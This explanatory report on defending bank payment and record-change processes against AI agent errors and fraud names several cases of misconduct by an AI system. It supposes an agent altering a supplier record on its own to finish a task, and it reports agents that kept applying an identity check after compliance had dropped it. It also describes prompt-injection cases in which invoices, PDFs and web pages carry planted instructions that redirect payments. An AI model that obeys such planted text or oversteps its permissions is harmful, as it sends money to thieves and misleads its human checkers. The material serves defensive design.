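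The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025. Losses rose from $2.77 billion in 2024 to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Wires and ACH payments made up 86% of the reported transactions. The total includes other forms of the fraud, such as fake orders from a chief executive, so the share that came from changed supplier records is unknown. Only about $30 million of the losses involved AI that victims noticed, such as a cloned voice. That figure measures criminals' own use of AI and doesn't cover cases where they deceived a company's AI agent.

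Victims who act quickly can get some of the money frozen. The FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in the 3,900 incidents it handled in 2025, some of which involved other kinds of fraud. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon reported losing over $6 million. Its bank was able to recall the wire because the FBI already knew the receiving account from a theft the month before. Recovery is less likely when a company learns of an altered record only weeks later, when its supplier complains.

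### When an agent reads the email

A thief can use prompt injection to plant a request to change bank details in a document that an agent will read. In a hypothetical example from Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, text in an invoice's notes field leads the agent to update the supplier's bank account. The permission check passes because the agent is allowed to update suppliers. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker with few rights gets a system with more rights to act for them.

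Planted instructions can also arrive by other routes. Blue41, a security company, found that a single €0.01 transfer could make a European bank's AI assistant deliver a convincing phishing message. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* demonstrates an attack in which a customer uploads a PDF and asks the assistant to add the beneficiary it names, and the PDF then hijacks the customer's banking session. That attack combined planted instructions with a flaw in how the chat window displayed text. Criminals have begun to use planted instructions for theft. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes two active campaigns that hid instructions in websites to make agents send payments.

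Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time against the later Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed into a chat better than attacks that came through tools and outside content, which is how an invoice reaches an agent.

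A low rate is less reassuring when a thief can easily make many attempts. If they made 15 attempts at each of 1,000 companies and matched the 2.0% rate, about 20 companies would have a record altered. Real invoices and agents differ from those in the test, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

A model that never obeyed planted text would still be exposed to the older fraud, because a genuine supplier that changes banks also sends a document asking for a new account number, and the agent can't tell from the document alone whether the request is honest. An agent could also make a bad change with no attacker involved. If a payment bounces while the agent is trying to clear the week's invoices, it might take an account number from an old email and update the record so that it can finish. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that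 unexpected actions like this can be hard to spot and can compound as the agent keeps working.

### Approving a new account number

Suppose an email asks a bank to change the account number of its cleaning contractor. The bank could handle the request in six steps.

1. The agent submits the change but cannot write it to the supplier record. The gate holds it as pending, and the old number stays in force.
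2. An employee phones the contractor on a number already on file and asks the contractor to read out its account number. Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* similarly advises using a different channel and the contact details on file, and never replying to the email.
3. A second approver, who hasn't seen the email, reviews the old and new numbers, the contract and the record of the call. The approver enters a provisional decision and only then opens the email.
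4. The bank notifies the contractor at its old contact addresses, including at least one that did not send the request. Any objection stops the change.
5. The new number becomes usable after five business days.
6. A different agent, which cannot edit supplier records, prepares the first payment, and a checker opens that payment individually.

The phone call is probably the most valuable step, but a thief can defeat it by getting the phone number changed first. The employee should use a number that has been on file for at least, say, 90 days, or one from the signed contract. The gate should supply the number, since an agent might take one from the email's signature. The contractor should read out the account number, because a busy contractor may just say yes if the employee reads it out.

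The second approver sees the email last because a good forgery includes a plausible story, such as a bank closing its local branch, and people tend to interpret later evidence to fit a story they already believe. The waiting period gives the recipient of the notice time to respond. The wait is a problem for a contractor whose old account has already closed, so the bank needs an exception for urgent payments, with two checkers and a second phone call.

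Segregation of duties already bars a clerk from both changing a supplier's record and paying that supplier, and the same ban should apply to agents. Giving two agents separate IDs is not enough if both can edit the record. The agent that prepares payments should choose only the supplier, and the gate should fill in the account number from the record. Text planted in an invoice then can't redirect a payment unless someone also approves a change to the record.

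These steps are slow, but companies change supplier accounts far less often than they pay suppliers. If 60 suppliers change banks in a year and each change needs 20 minutes of staff time, the procedure takes 20 hours a year. A short supplier list reduces the work further. Experts interviewed for the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* recommend keeping the list small, confirming that a supplier is real before adding it, and scanning for suspicious entries, such as two suppliers with the same bank account. The gate can run that last check on every proposed change.

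### Ranking the fields

The bank should set tiers for a customer record field by field.

| Field | What a false value could allow | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Payee's account number | Theft of every later payment | 3 |
| Phone number that receives login codes | Takeover of the account | 3 |
| Email address that receives password resets | Takeover of the account | 3 |
| Mailing address | Theft of cards and statements | 2 |
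| Preferred language for letters | Confusion | 1 |

A customer's phone number is as sensitive as the account number because whoever receives the login codes may be able to send the money. In a SIM swap, a thief persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to the thief's phone. The FBI counted 971 complaints of SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. A thief who gets a bank's agent to change the number on file achieves much the same result without involving the phone company. Account takeovers that involved impersonating a bank's support staff cost victims far more, about $360 million in roughly 4,700 complaints.

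### Five thousand corrected addresses

Suppose an agent compares a bank's customer file with a postal database and proposes 5,000 corrected addresses. At three minutes each, one checker would need 250 hours to review them. The checker can instead approve the batch in stages, while software separate from the agent does most of the comparison.

The software first applies validation rules. It rejects any item that changes a field other than the address, removes an apartment number, or produces an address missing from the postal database. It sets aside items for any customer who recently changed a phone number or ordered a card, and items that would give several unrelated customers the same address.

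It then compares the old and new values, highlights the differences and groups them. Suppose 4,910 items change only the spelling, format or postal code, and 90 give the customer a different house, street or town. The checker reads all 90 in four and a half hours and a random sample of 300 from the rest. If the sample contains no errors, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

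highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / sample size = 3 / 300 = 1%

Up to 49 of the 4,910 could still be wrong. Sampling is also poor at finding a few deliberate changes. If a thief had put 12 false addresses in the batch, a random sample of 300 from all 5,000 would miss all of them about 48% of the time. Grouping does better because a false address would usually be among the 90 that the checker reads.

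The gate then applies 50 changes chosen at random, then 500, and finally the remaining 4,450. The pauses between batches have to be long enough for mistakes to appear. Returned mail can take weeks to reveal a wrong address, so the bank could text the first 50 customers to ask whether the new address is right. It should send no cards to the changed addresses in the meantime.

The bank also needs a way to undo the batch, and should test it by reversing the first 50 changes and applying them again. The software should restore an old address only where the record still contains the value from the batch, so that it doesn't erase the new address of a customer who has since moved. A reversal is also a bulk change and needs the checker's approval. The checker should approve it along with the batch, so that whoever is on duty can start it immediately. Reversing the changes won't recall letters already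 mailed, so the bank should keep a list of what it sent to the changed addresses.

### Agents in customer onboarding

Many customer records begin with onboarding, when a bank or lender checks who an applicant is. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system in which agents run these checks for a US consumer credit product. The old process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. The agents resolved about four in five cases the same day. The rest went to human reviewers, who finished within a week, so the harder cases may not have been resolved any faster than before.

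The system's design rests on five runtime control invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every case.

1. Every step carries the same case number.
2. An agent can use only the tools allowed for its role and task.
3. Any step that depends on a policy uses the currently approved version.
4. The model receives extracted fields with personal data removed, never the raw document.
5. Staff can reconstruct the full basis of a decision from the case number.

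In the paper's reference design, the software sends a case to a person if it can't confirm all five conditions. Guda and colleagues prove that this check passes exactly when the conditions hold, assuming that every tool call goes through the gate, that nobody can alter the logs, and that the permissions and policy labels are correct. The proof concerns whether the lender can account for a decision, not whether the decision is right.

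The fourth condition is the most useful against prompt injection, because an agent that receives an account number only as a string of digits isn't exposed to instructions hidden in the text beside it. But a name field could still carry a short instruction, and the account number could still belong to a thief. The second condition doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it properly has. For example, an agent authorized to update supplier records could enter the wrong account.

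The paper is most informative about what went wrong. The agents first ran on service accounts with far more access than they needed, which reviewers flagged although nobody had abused the access. The agents also kept demanding an extra identity check from applicants with high credit scores after the compliance team had dropped that requirement, because a reviewer hadn't yet approved the new policy document. Internal auditors found this problem rather than the system's own monitoring. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person while an update awaits approval.

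All of this comes from one confidential deployment, described by people who worked on it. They don't report how many applicants the agents wrongly approved or how the system performed under attack. Their public code is separate from the live system and runs on synthetic data. The paper is therefore better evidence of which problems arise than of how well the controls work.

One of those problems applies to record changes. Roughly one applicant in nine had only one working contact channel, usually because they had lost access to an old email address, and the system had no way to approve them. A bank that confirms changes through a second channel will have such customers too. It could let them prove their identity at a branch, since otherwise they could never replace the lost address.

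## What the human checker sees

A checker who approves a payment sees only a screen that describes it. If the screen leaves something out or shows something false, the wrong payment can go out even when the gate sends exactly what the checker approved. Two very expensive approval failures happened this way, and neither involved an AI agent.

### Citibank's accidental repayment

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. A few lenders were exchanging their shares for a new loan, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest owed up to that day, about $8 million in total. The principal was to stay in the bank.

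According to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a Second Circuit federal appeals decision, the easiest and perhaps only way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps money inside the bank. Citibank's procedure, which it called six-eye approval, required three people. A maker at Wipro, an Indian contractor, entered the payment, a Wipro team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval.

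The maker put the wash account in a field labelled "PRINCIPAL", so the screen seemed to show the principal going to that account. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, which reproduces the screen, interprets it the same way. But Flexcube kept the principal in the bank only if staff also entered the wash account in two other fields, "FRONT" and "FUND". Jesse Furman, the trial judge, found that all three people believed the one field was enough. Flexcube warned them that money would leave the bank but didn't give an amount. They expected the interest to leave, so the same warning would have looked normal on a correct payment. Citibank sent the lenders the entire principal along with the interest and discovered the mistake the next day.

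The third reviewer added almost nothing, because all three misunderstood the field in the same way. They checked the settings but needed to see the result, such as "Leaving the bank: $902 million. Interest owed: $8 million." Software could produce that line by working out where the money would go before releasing it. An AI agent that took the "PRINCIPAL" label at face value would fill in the form just as the maker did. It would then probably describe the transaction as an interest payment, which would match the form but understate the amount leaving the bank by $894 million.

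According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million. In February 2021 Judge Furman ruled that these lenders could keep the money under a New York rule that sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a real debt. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment on September 8, 2022, and sent the case back. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't entitled to repayment at the time.

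Citibank had a stronger claim because the loan had three years left to run and investors, understanding Revlon to be deeply insolvent, were trading it at 20% to 30% of its face value. A bank that accidentally repaid an overdue debt to an unsuspecting lender would have a much weaker claim.

### The Bybit theft

Citibank's staff misread an unaltered screen, whereas thieves altered the screen at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. On February 21, 2025, the thieves took more than $1.4 billion from a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction.

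The signers used a web interface from another company, Safe. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the thieves compromised a Safe developer's computer and added code that interfered only with Bybit's transactions. When a signer approved a routine transfer, the code replaced it with an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signer's device signed that instruction, and the code then restored the original transfer details, so the next signer probably saw a routine transfer too.

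The signers could also look at their hardware wallets, the small separate devices that produced the signatures. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said he hadn't checked the transaction data on his device, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Checking might not have helped, because some devices show such data only as long strings of characters and others can't show it at all. The most important difference was in the field for the type of operation, where a 0 had become a 1. Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type before, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have approved it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a study of wallet screens, criticizes current wallets for failing to turn this data into a readable account of what a transaction will do.

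Three approvals gave Bybit little more protection than one, because all the signers relied on the same interface. A bank has a similar weakness if its approvers all use one web portal. A separate device helps only if it gets the payment details by another route and shows them in words the approver can understand. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that only made transfers, since a device can display a transfer legibly. They also suggest automatically checking each signed transaction against fixed policies. In a bank, the agent's mandate limits the kinds of transactions it can make, and the approval gate checks each one against policy.

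### Dynamic linking

European payment law addresses part of this problem with a requirement called dynamic linking. For remote payments, the payer must see the amount and the payee while authenticating. The authentication code must be specific to both, and it becomes invalid if either one changes (summarized in Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*).

Suppose a French company's treasurer uses a phone to approve a payment of €18,400 to Dupont Nettoyage. If the company's agent then changes the amount to €81,400, the bank must reject the code from that approval. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) compares this rule with the Bybit theft, in which the signers authorized something other than what they saw.

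Dynamic linking covers only a payment's amount and payee, whereas the digest that an approval gate stores can cover every field. A treasurer who approves a forged invoice sees the forger's amount and payee, and the code for that payment is valid. The rule also protects the treasurer only as long as the phone displays the payment that the code covers. Many corporate payments fall outside the rule, because banks may skip this authentication for companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems if the regulator is satisfied that those systems are at least as secure.

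### The agent's explanation

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025), from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, says an approval screen should show what the agent will do, why it chose that action and what the consequences could be. Showing the agent's reasons is risky, especially at the top of the screen, because they can be clear and confident but wrong. If an invoice misled the agent, the agent will write its explanation from the same invoice, and the explanation will fit the wrong payment.

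In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right roughly 70% of the time, and most also saw its written explanation. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the model more often but didn't make them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. More persuasive wording didn't increase reliance further, so asking the agent for a plainer tone probably won't solve the problem.

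*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder result. People followed 74.6% of correct advice when it came with an explanation, up from 69.9% without one. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations therefore offer a modest benefit to most users of AI advice, but they didn't help people catch wrong advice, which is a checker's job.

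However, there is good evidence that seeing a model's explanations can help people catch its errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw the model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. They also recovered from 47.5% of the model's errors, more than any other group.

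The difference may be in how easily a reader can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument. But if an agent writes "the invoice matches the contract", the checker can't test the claim without seeing the contract. Showing the contract's price clause beside the invoice, with the two amounts highlighted, would be more useful. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written AI reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect.

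The screen should probably leave out the agent's confidence too. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judging loan applications relied on the AI more when it reported high confidence. This makes sense if confidence tracks accuracy, but an agent that has accepted a forged invoice may report the same confidence as usual.

A list of the agent's steps can mislead people as well. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that works in a web browser. One participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the cart contained two. Participants working with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. People who accepted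 a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is more worrying for a bank, because a confident checker sees less reason to phone the supplier.

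### A test of four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval screens for agents. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and file name look fine, so the checker can spot the problem only by knowing the original instruction and where the file's contents came from.

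Eighty people each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
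| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organizing them around the effect seems to help further, but the evidence is weaker. The last screen briefly stated the combined effect and linked that statement to the recorded steps behind it, without labeling the request as safe or unsafe. After adjustment, it cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point increase.

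The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, so trained bank staff might do better. But half the requests in the study were unsafe, and a bank's checker sees far fewer than that and may be less alert. Even with the best screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The facts on that screen came from separate software that recorded what the agent did. In another test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a checker would have no warning of the rest.

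### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A bank can also hide the agent's proposal until the checker has made a provisional decision. *Trusting the Tool* and *Is That Clear?* (2026) both cite earlier research in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance. *Is That Clear?* adds that people tend to like such designs less, so a bank should expect its checkers to complain.

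Hiding the AI's answer can also make people less accurate when the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on questions about which the model was unsure. Seeing the model's top two answers made people 17.4 points more accurate where the model was right, but only 5.3 points more accurate where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. Other people worked through parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. Their results didn't show the same imbalance, but where the model was right they scored 25.1 points below the people who saw its answers. Hiding the answers would therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants the best average score. A payment checker can more easily accept the lower accuracy, because wrongly questioning a good payment usually leads only to a phone call, while approving a bad one can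 lose the whole amount.

For payments, the simplest version is to have the checker type in the amount and the last four digits of the account number from the invoice. The gate compares these with the agent's entry and the supplier record. This takes perhaps 20 seconds and requires the checker to open the invoice. The comparison catches cases where the agent misread the invoice. It also catches a forged account number if the supplier record is right.

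Checkers also need a way to say that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped withholding judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy partly reversed this. A screen with only "Approve" and "Reject" makes the problem worse, because a checker with a vague doubt has no good reason to reject. A third button could send the payment to a colleague or request a specific document. The bank shouldn't count its use against the checker.

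### Two screens for the same payment

Suppose an agent prepares an $18,400 instant payment to the bank's cleaning contractor for October. The bank already paid the October invoice on November 3, but the contractor mistakenly sent a second one under a new invoice number. The contractor also changed banks recently, and staff approved the new account number.

A poor screen might read, "Pay cleaning contractor $18,400. The invoice matches the contract and last month's amount. Confidence: 97%." Below this text, the screen shows "Approve" and "Reject" buttons and a link to the invoice. Everything the agent wrote about the invoice is true, and a checker would very likely approve the payment.

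A good screen for the same payment would have seven parts.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | $18,400 leaves the bank's expense account now and goes to the cleaning contractor, account ending 7734 |
| Source evidence | The invoice as it arrived, the contract's price clause and the site manager's confirmation of the work |
| Changed fields | The contractor's account number ended in 4471 until November 9. Two employees approved the change |
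| Rule results | Within the agent's limit: passed. New invoice number: passed. One payment per month of service: failed |
| What is unusual | This is the second payment for October. The bank paid $18,400 on November 3 |
| Can the bank undo it? | No. The payment is final within seconds, and the contractor would have to agree to return it |
| Cost of rejecting | None before December 1, when the invoice is due |

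The gate should write all of this from its own records, using fixed templates, because an agent that controls the wording can mislead the checker without changing the payment. The gate should also fetch the documents itself, since the agent might attach the wrong invoice or an altered one. It should also display any hidden text in the invoice.

The approval screen should show the documents, not just link to them. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which sources helped people reject wrong AI answers, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind such links. The screen should also highlight unusual facts, but only a few, because checkers learn to ignore a warning that appears on every payment.

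Designers can easily forget to show the consequences of rejecting a payment, although these may affect the decision more than anything else on the screen. A checker who thinks a supplier is waiting for its money may approve a doubtful payment to avoid causing trouble. Here the checker can see that there is time to phone the contractor. If the payment were wages due that evening, the screen should show that deadline, so the checker could ask a colleague for help immediately instead of leaving the payment in the queue. The gate should take the deadline from the contract or the payroll calendar rather than the invoice, because forged invoices are often marked urgent.

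## Approval fatigue and how to measure it

Approval fatigue means that checkers review less carefully as the number of routine approvals grows. Even a well-designed approval screen loses some of its value when a checker has already reviewed hundreds of payments that day. Fatigue is hard to detect because a checker who has stopped reading approves nearly the same payments as one who reads everything.

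Suppose an agent sends one checker 600 payments a day. Reviewing them at 45 seconds each takes seven and a half hours, which leaves no time to phone a supplier. If 1 payment in 500 is wrong, the checker receives about one incorrect payment a day. Someone who approved all 600 without opening an invoice would still be right 99.8% of the time, and might not hear about the mistake for weeks.

### Why checkers miss errors

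The best evidence shows that people miss things more often when they are rare, even with unlimited time to look. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the searches, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. If 1 payment in 500 contains an error, errors are five times rarer than the targets people missed 30% of the time.

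Experts have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. When six of them later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The second session was obviously a test, so rarity wasn't the only difference, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the first, when they thought the patients were real.

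People also seem to miss rare kinds of target even when targets overall are common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a phone game in which players look for banned items in X-rayed bags. According to Medical Xpress (2013), players found the 30 rarest items 27% of the time, but found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Half the bags contained something to find, so the players hadn't just stopped looking. A checker who regularly catches wrong amounts might still miss the year's only altered account number.

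It is less clear how far findings about images apply to payments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items doesn't reliably change. Professional experience made no reliable difference. The largest reported effects came from small studies, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

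This is partly good news for banks, because a checker needs little judgment to recognize a wrong account number after comparing it with the right one. But Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, how long people search before they give up. For a checker, that threshold determines whether they open the invoice at all.

Automation bias differs from approval fatigue in that the checker may look carefully and still trust the machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced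 ones.

A payment checker should be able to resist better than that, because they can settle a question by reading the contract, which isn't possible with a blurry image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check. The same checker may therefore be reliable on supplier invoices but poor on, say, a complicated loan repayment.

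Attention also fades over time. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that participants in a video surveillance simulation missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. The rarity of the threats probably contributed along with the long watch, since people stop expecting something that appears once an hour. A checker has a small advantage over a guard watching screens because the checker must at least click on each payment.

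Time pressure is a more obvious cause, but the evidence on it is less clear. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits made no reliable difference to the effect of rarity, perhaps because experiments with short limits tend to use simpler displays. In a bank, time pressure probably does harm in a more basic way, because a checker with 45 seconds can't read a contract, however alert they are.

Finally, a checker may relax because someone else has checked, or will. Suppose one checker working alone catches 70% of errors. Two such checkers working independently would catch 91%. If each relaxes to 45% because of the other, the pair catches about 70%, so the bank pays for a second checker with almost no gain in errors caught. Direct evidence that checkers relax for this reason is thin. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that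 experiments on having two people search have mixed results. Those experiments don't show what either person assumed about the other. A bank can cheaply reduce the temptation to relax by hiding the first approver's decision from the second.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

The closest evidence about AI agents comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. People may give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

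Anthropic then tested whether people notice a bad request. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A payment checker who spends 45 seconds on each approval would reach the fiftieth in under 40 minutes.

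There are good reasons to expect a bank's checkers to do better than 13.6%. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk, and checking wasn't their main task. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Still, the decline seems more likely to carry over to banks than the exact percentages.

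### A company that doubled its output

More volume doesn't always lead to worse results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Each reviewer's load also doubled, but the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after adding an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code than a new feature, though He and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

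Humans reviewed 68% of code changes, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment, and these silent approvals made up almost all of the extra load.

The steady results have at least three possible explanations: the automated reviews worked, the code needed less human review than it used to, or the measures were too coarse to show the harm. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A bank can't tell from this study which explanation would apply to its payments, and a bad code change is much easier to reverse than an instant payment is to recall. The study is a good reason not to assume that 600 approvals a day must end in disaster, but a bank would have to show that its own results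 had not worsened.

Heavier review loads may also affect the checking of work that no agent prepared. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. The second group probably includes some changes made with untraceable AI use. But if reviewers divide a limited amount of attention across everything they check, a bank that adds an agent's payments to an existing queue could weaken the checking of its clerks' payments too.

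### What to measure

The approval rate is the easiest number to collect but, by itself, one of the least useful. If 1 payment in 500 is wrong, a perfect checker approves 99.8% of payments and one who never reads them approves 100%. Over 20 working days, the perfect checker would reject 24 of 12,000 payments. A supervisor might notice a checker who rejected none, but one who rejected 24 correct payments would have the same approval rate as one who caught every error. Similarly, hospital doctors dismiss many drug-safety alerts, and the dismissal rate alone doesn't show how many of those dismissals were correct.

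The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends regular audits of human oversight. It suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. It says only that a low rejection rate "may signal" rubber-stamping, and that caution is right because the agent may simply make few mistakes. Outliers need similar care, because a checker who rejects far more than the others may be the only one still reading the invoices.

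Time per decision is better for detecting bad reviews than for confirming good ones. Nobody can compare an invoice with a contract in four seconds, but a three-minute review may include two minutes of answering email. The bank should compare times within one type of payment and record which documents the checker opened. A minimum review time doesn't ensure a careful review, because checkers can wait without looking at the documents. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones.

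In a blind second review, another checker decides on the same payment without seeing the first decision. The raw agreement rate is misleading because two checkers who each rejected 1% of payments at random would agree 98% of the time. The disagreements are more informative, provided a third person settles them from the documents. If 1 in 500 payments contains an error, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none, so the bank learns more if it concentrates on rejected payments, first payments to new accounts and other cases where mistakes are likely.

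Seeded errors avoid that shortage because the bank plants the mistakes itself and knows where they are. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a planted image, and those who fall below a monthly standard get extra training. The detection figures are secret, so outsiders can't see how well the system works.

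In a bank, the approval gate could copy a real payment, change one digit of the account number and put the copy in the queue. The gate must block the copy even if the checker approves it. If the checker rejects it, the screen should immediately show that it was a test, so that nobody phones the supplier. Evans and colleagues used a similar safeguard, telling radiologists that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report.

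To look for drift, the bank can break these measures down by hour of the shift and number of approvals already made. It should plant the errors at random times, because otherwise a checker who seems to tire in the afternoon may only be getting harder payments then.

### Estimating a catch rate

Suppose a bank plants one error a day in a checker's queue for ten weeks, 50 in all, and the checker catches 35. The estimated catch rate, with an approximate 95% range, is:

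catch rate = 35 / 50 = 70%

range ≈ 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 57% to 83%

The checker's queue contains about 300 real errors in a 250-day year. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the checker misses about 90 of them, with a plausible range of 51 to 129. This range is too wide to rank two colleagues who scored 66% and 74%, but it would be narrow enough to show that a checker is less reliable than the 90% the bank had assumed.

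| Planted errors | Plausible range if the checker catches 70% | Time needed at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 52% to 88% | 5 weeks |
| 50 | 57% to 83% | 10 weeks |
| 200 | 64% to 76% | 40 weeks |
| 500 | 66% to 74% | About 2 years |

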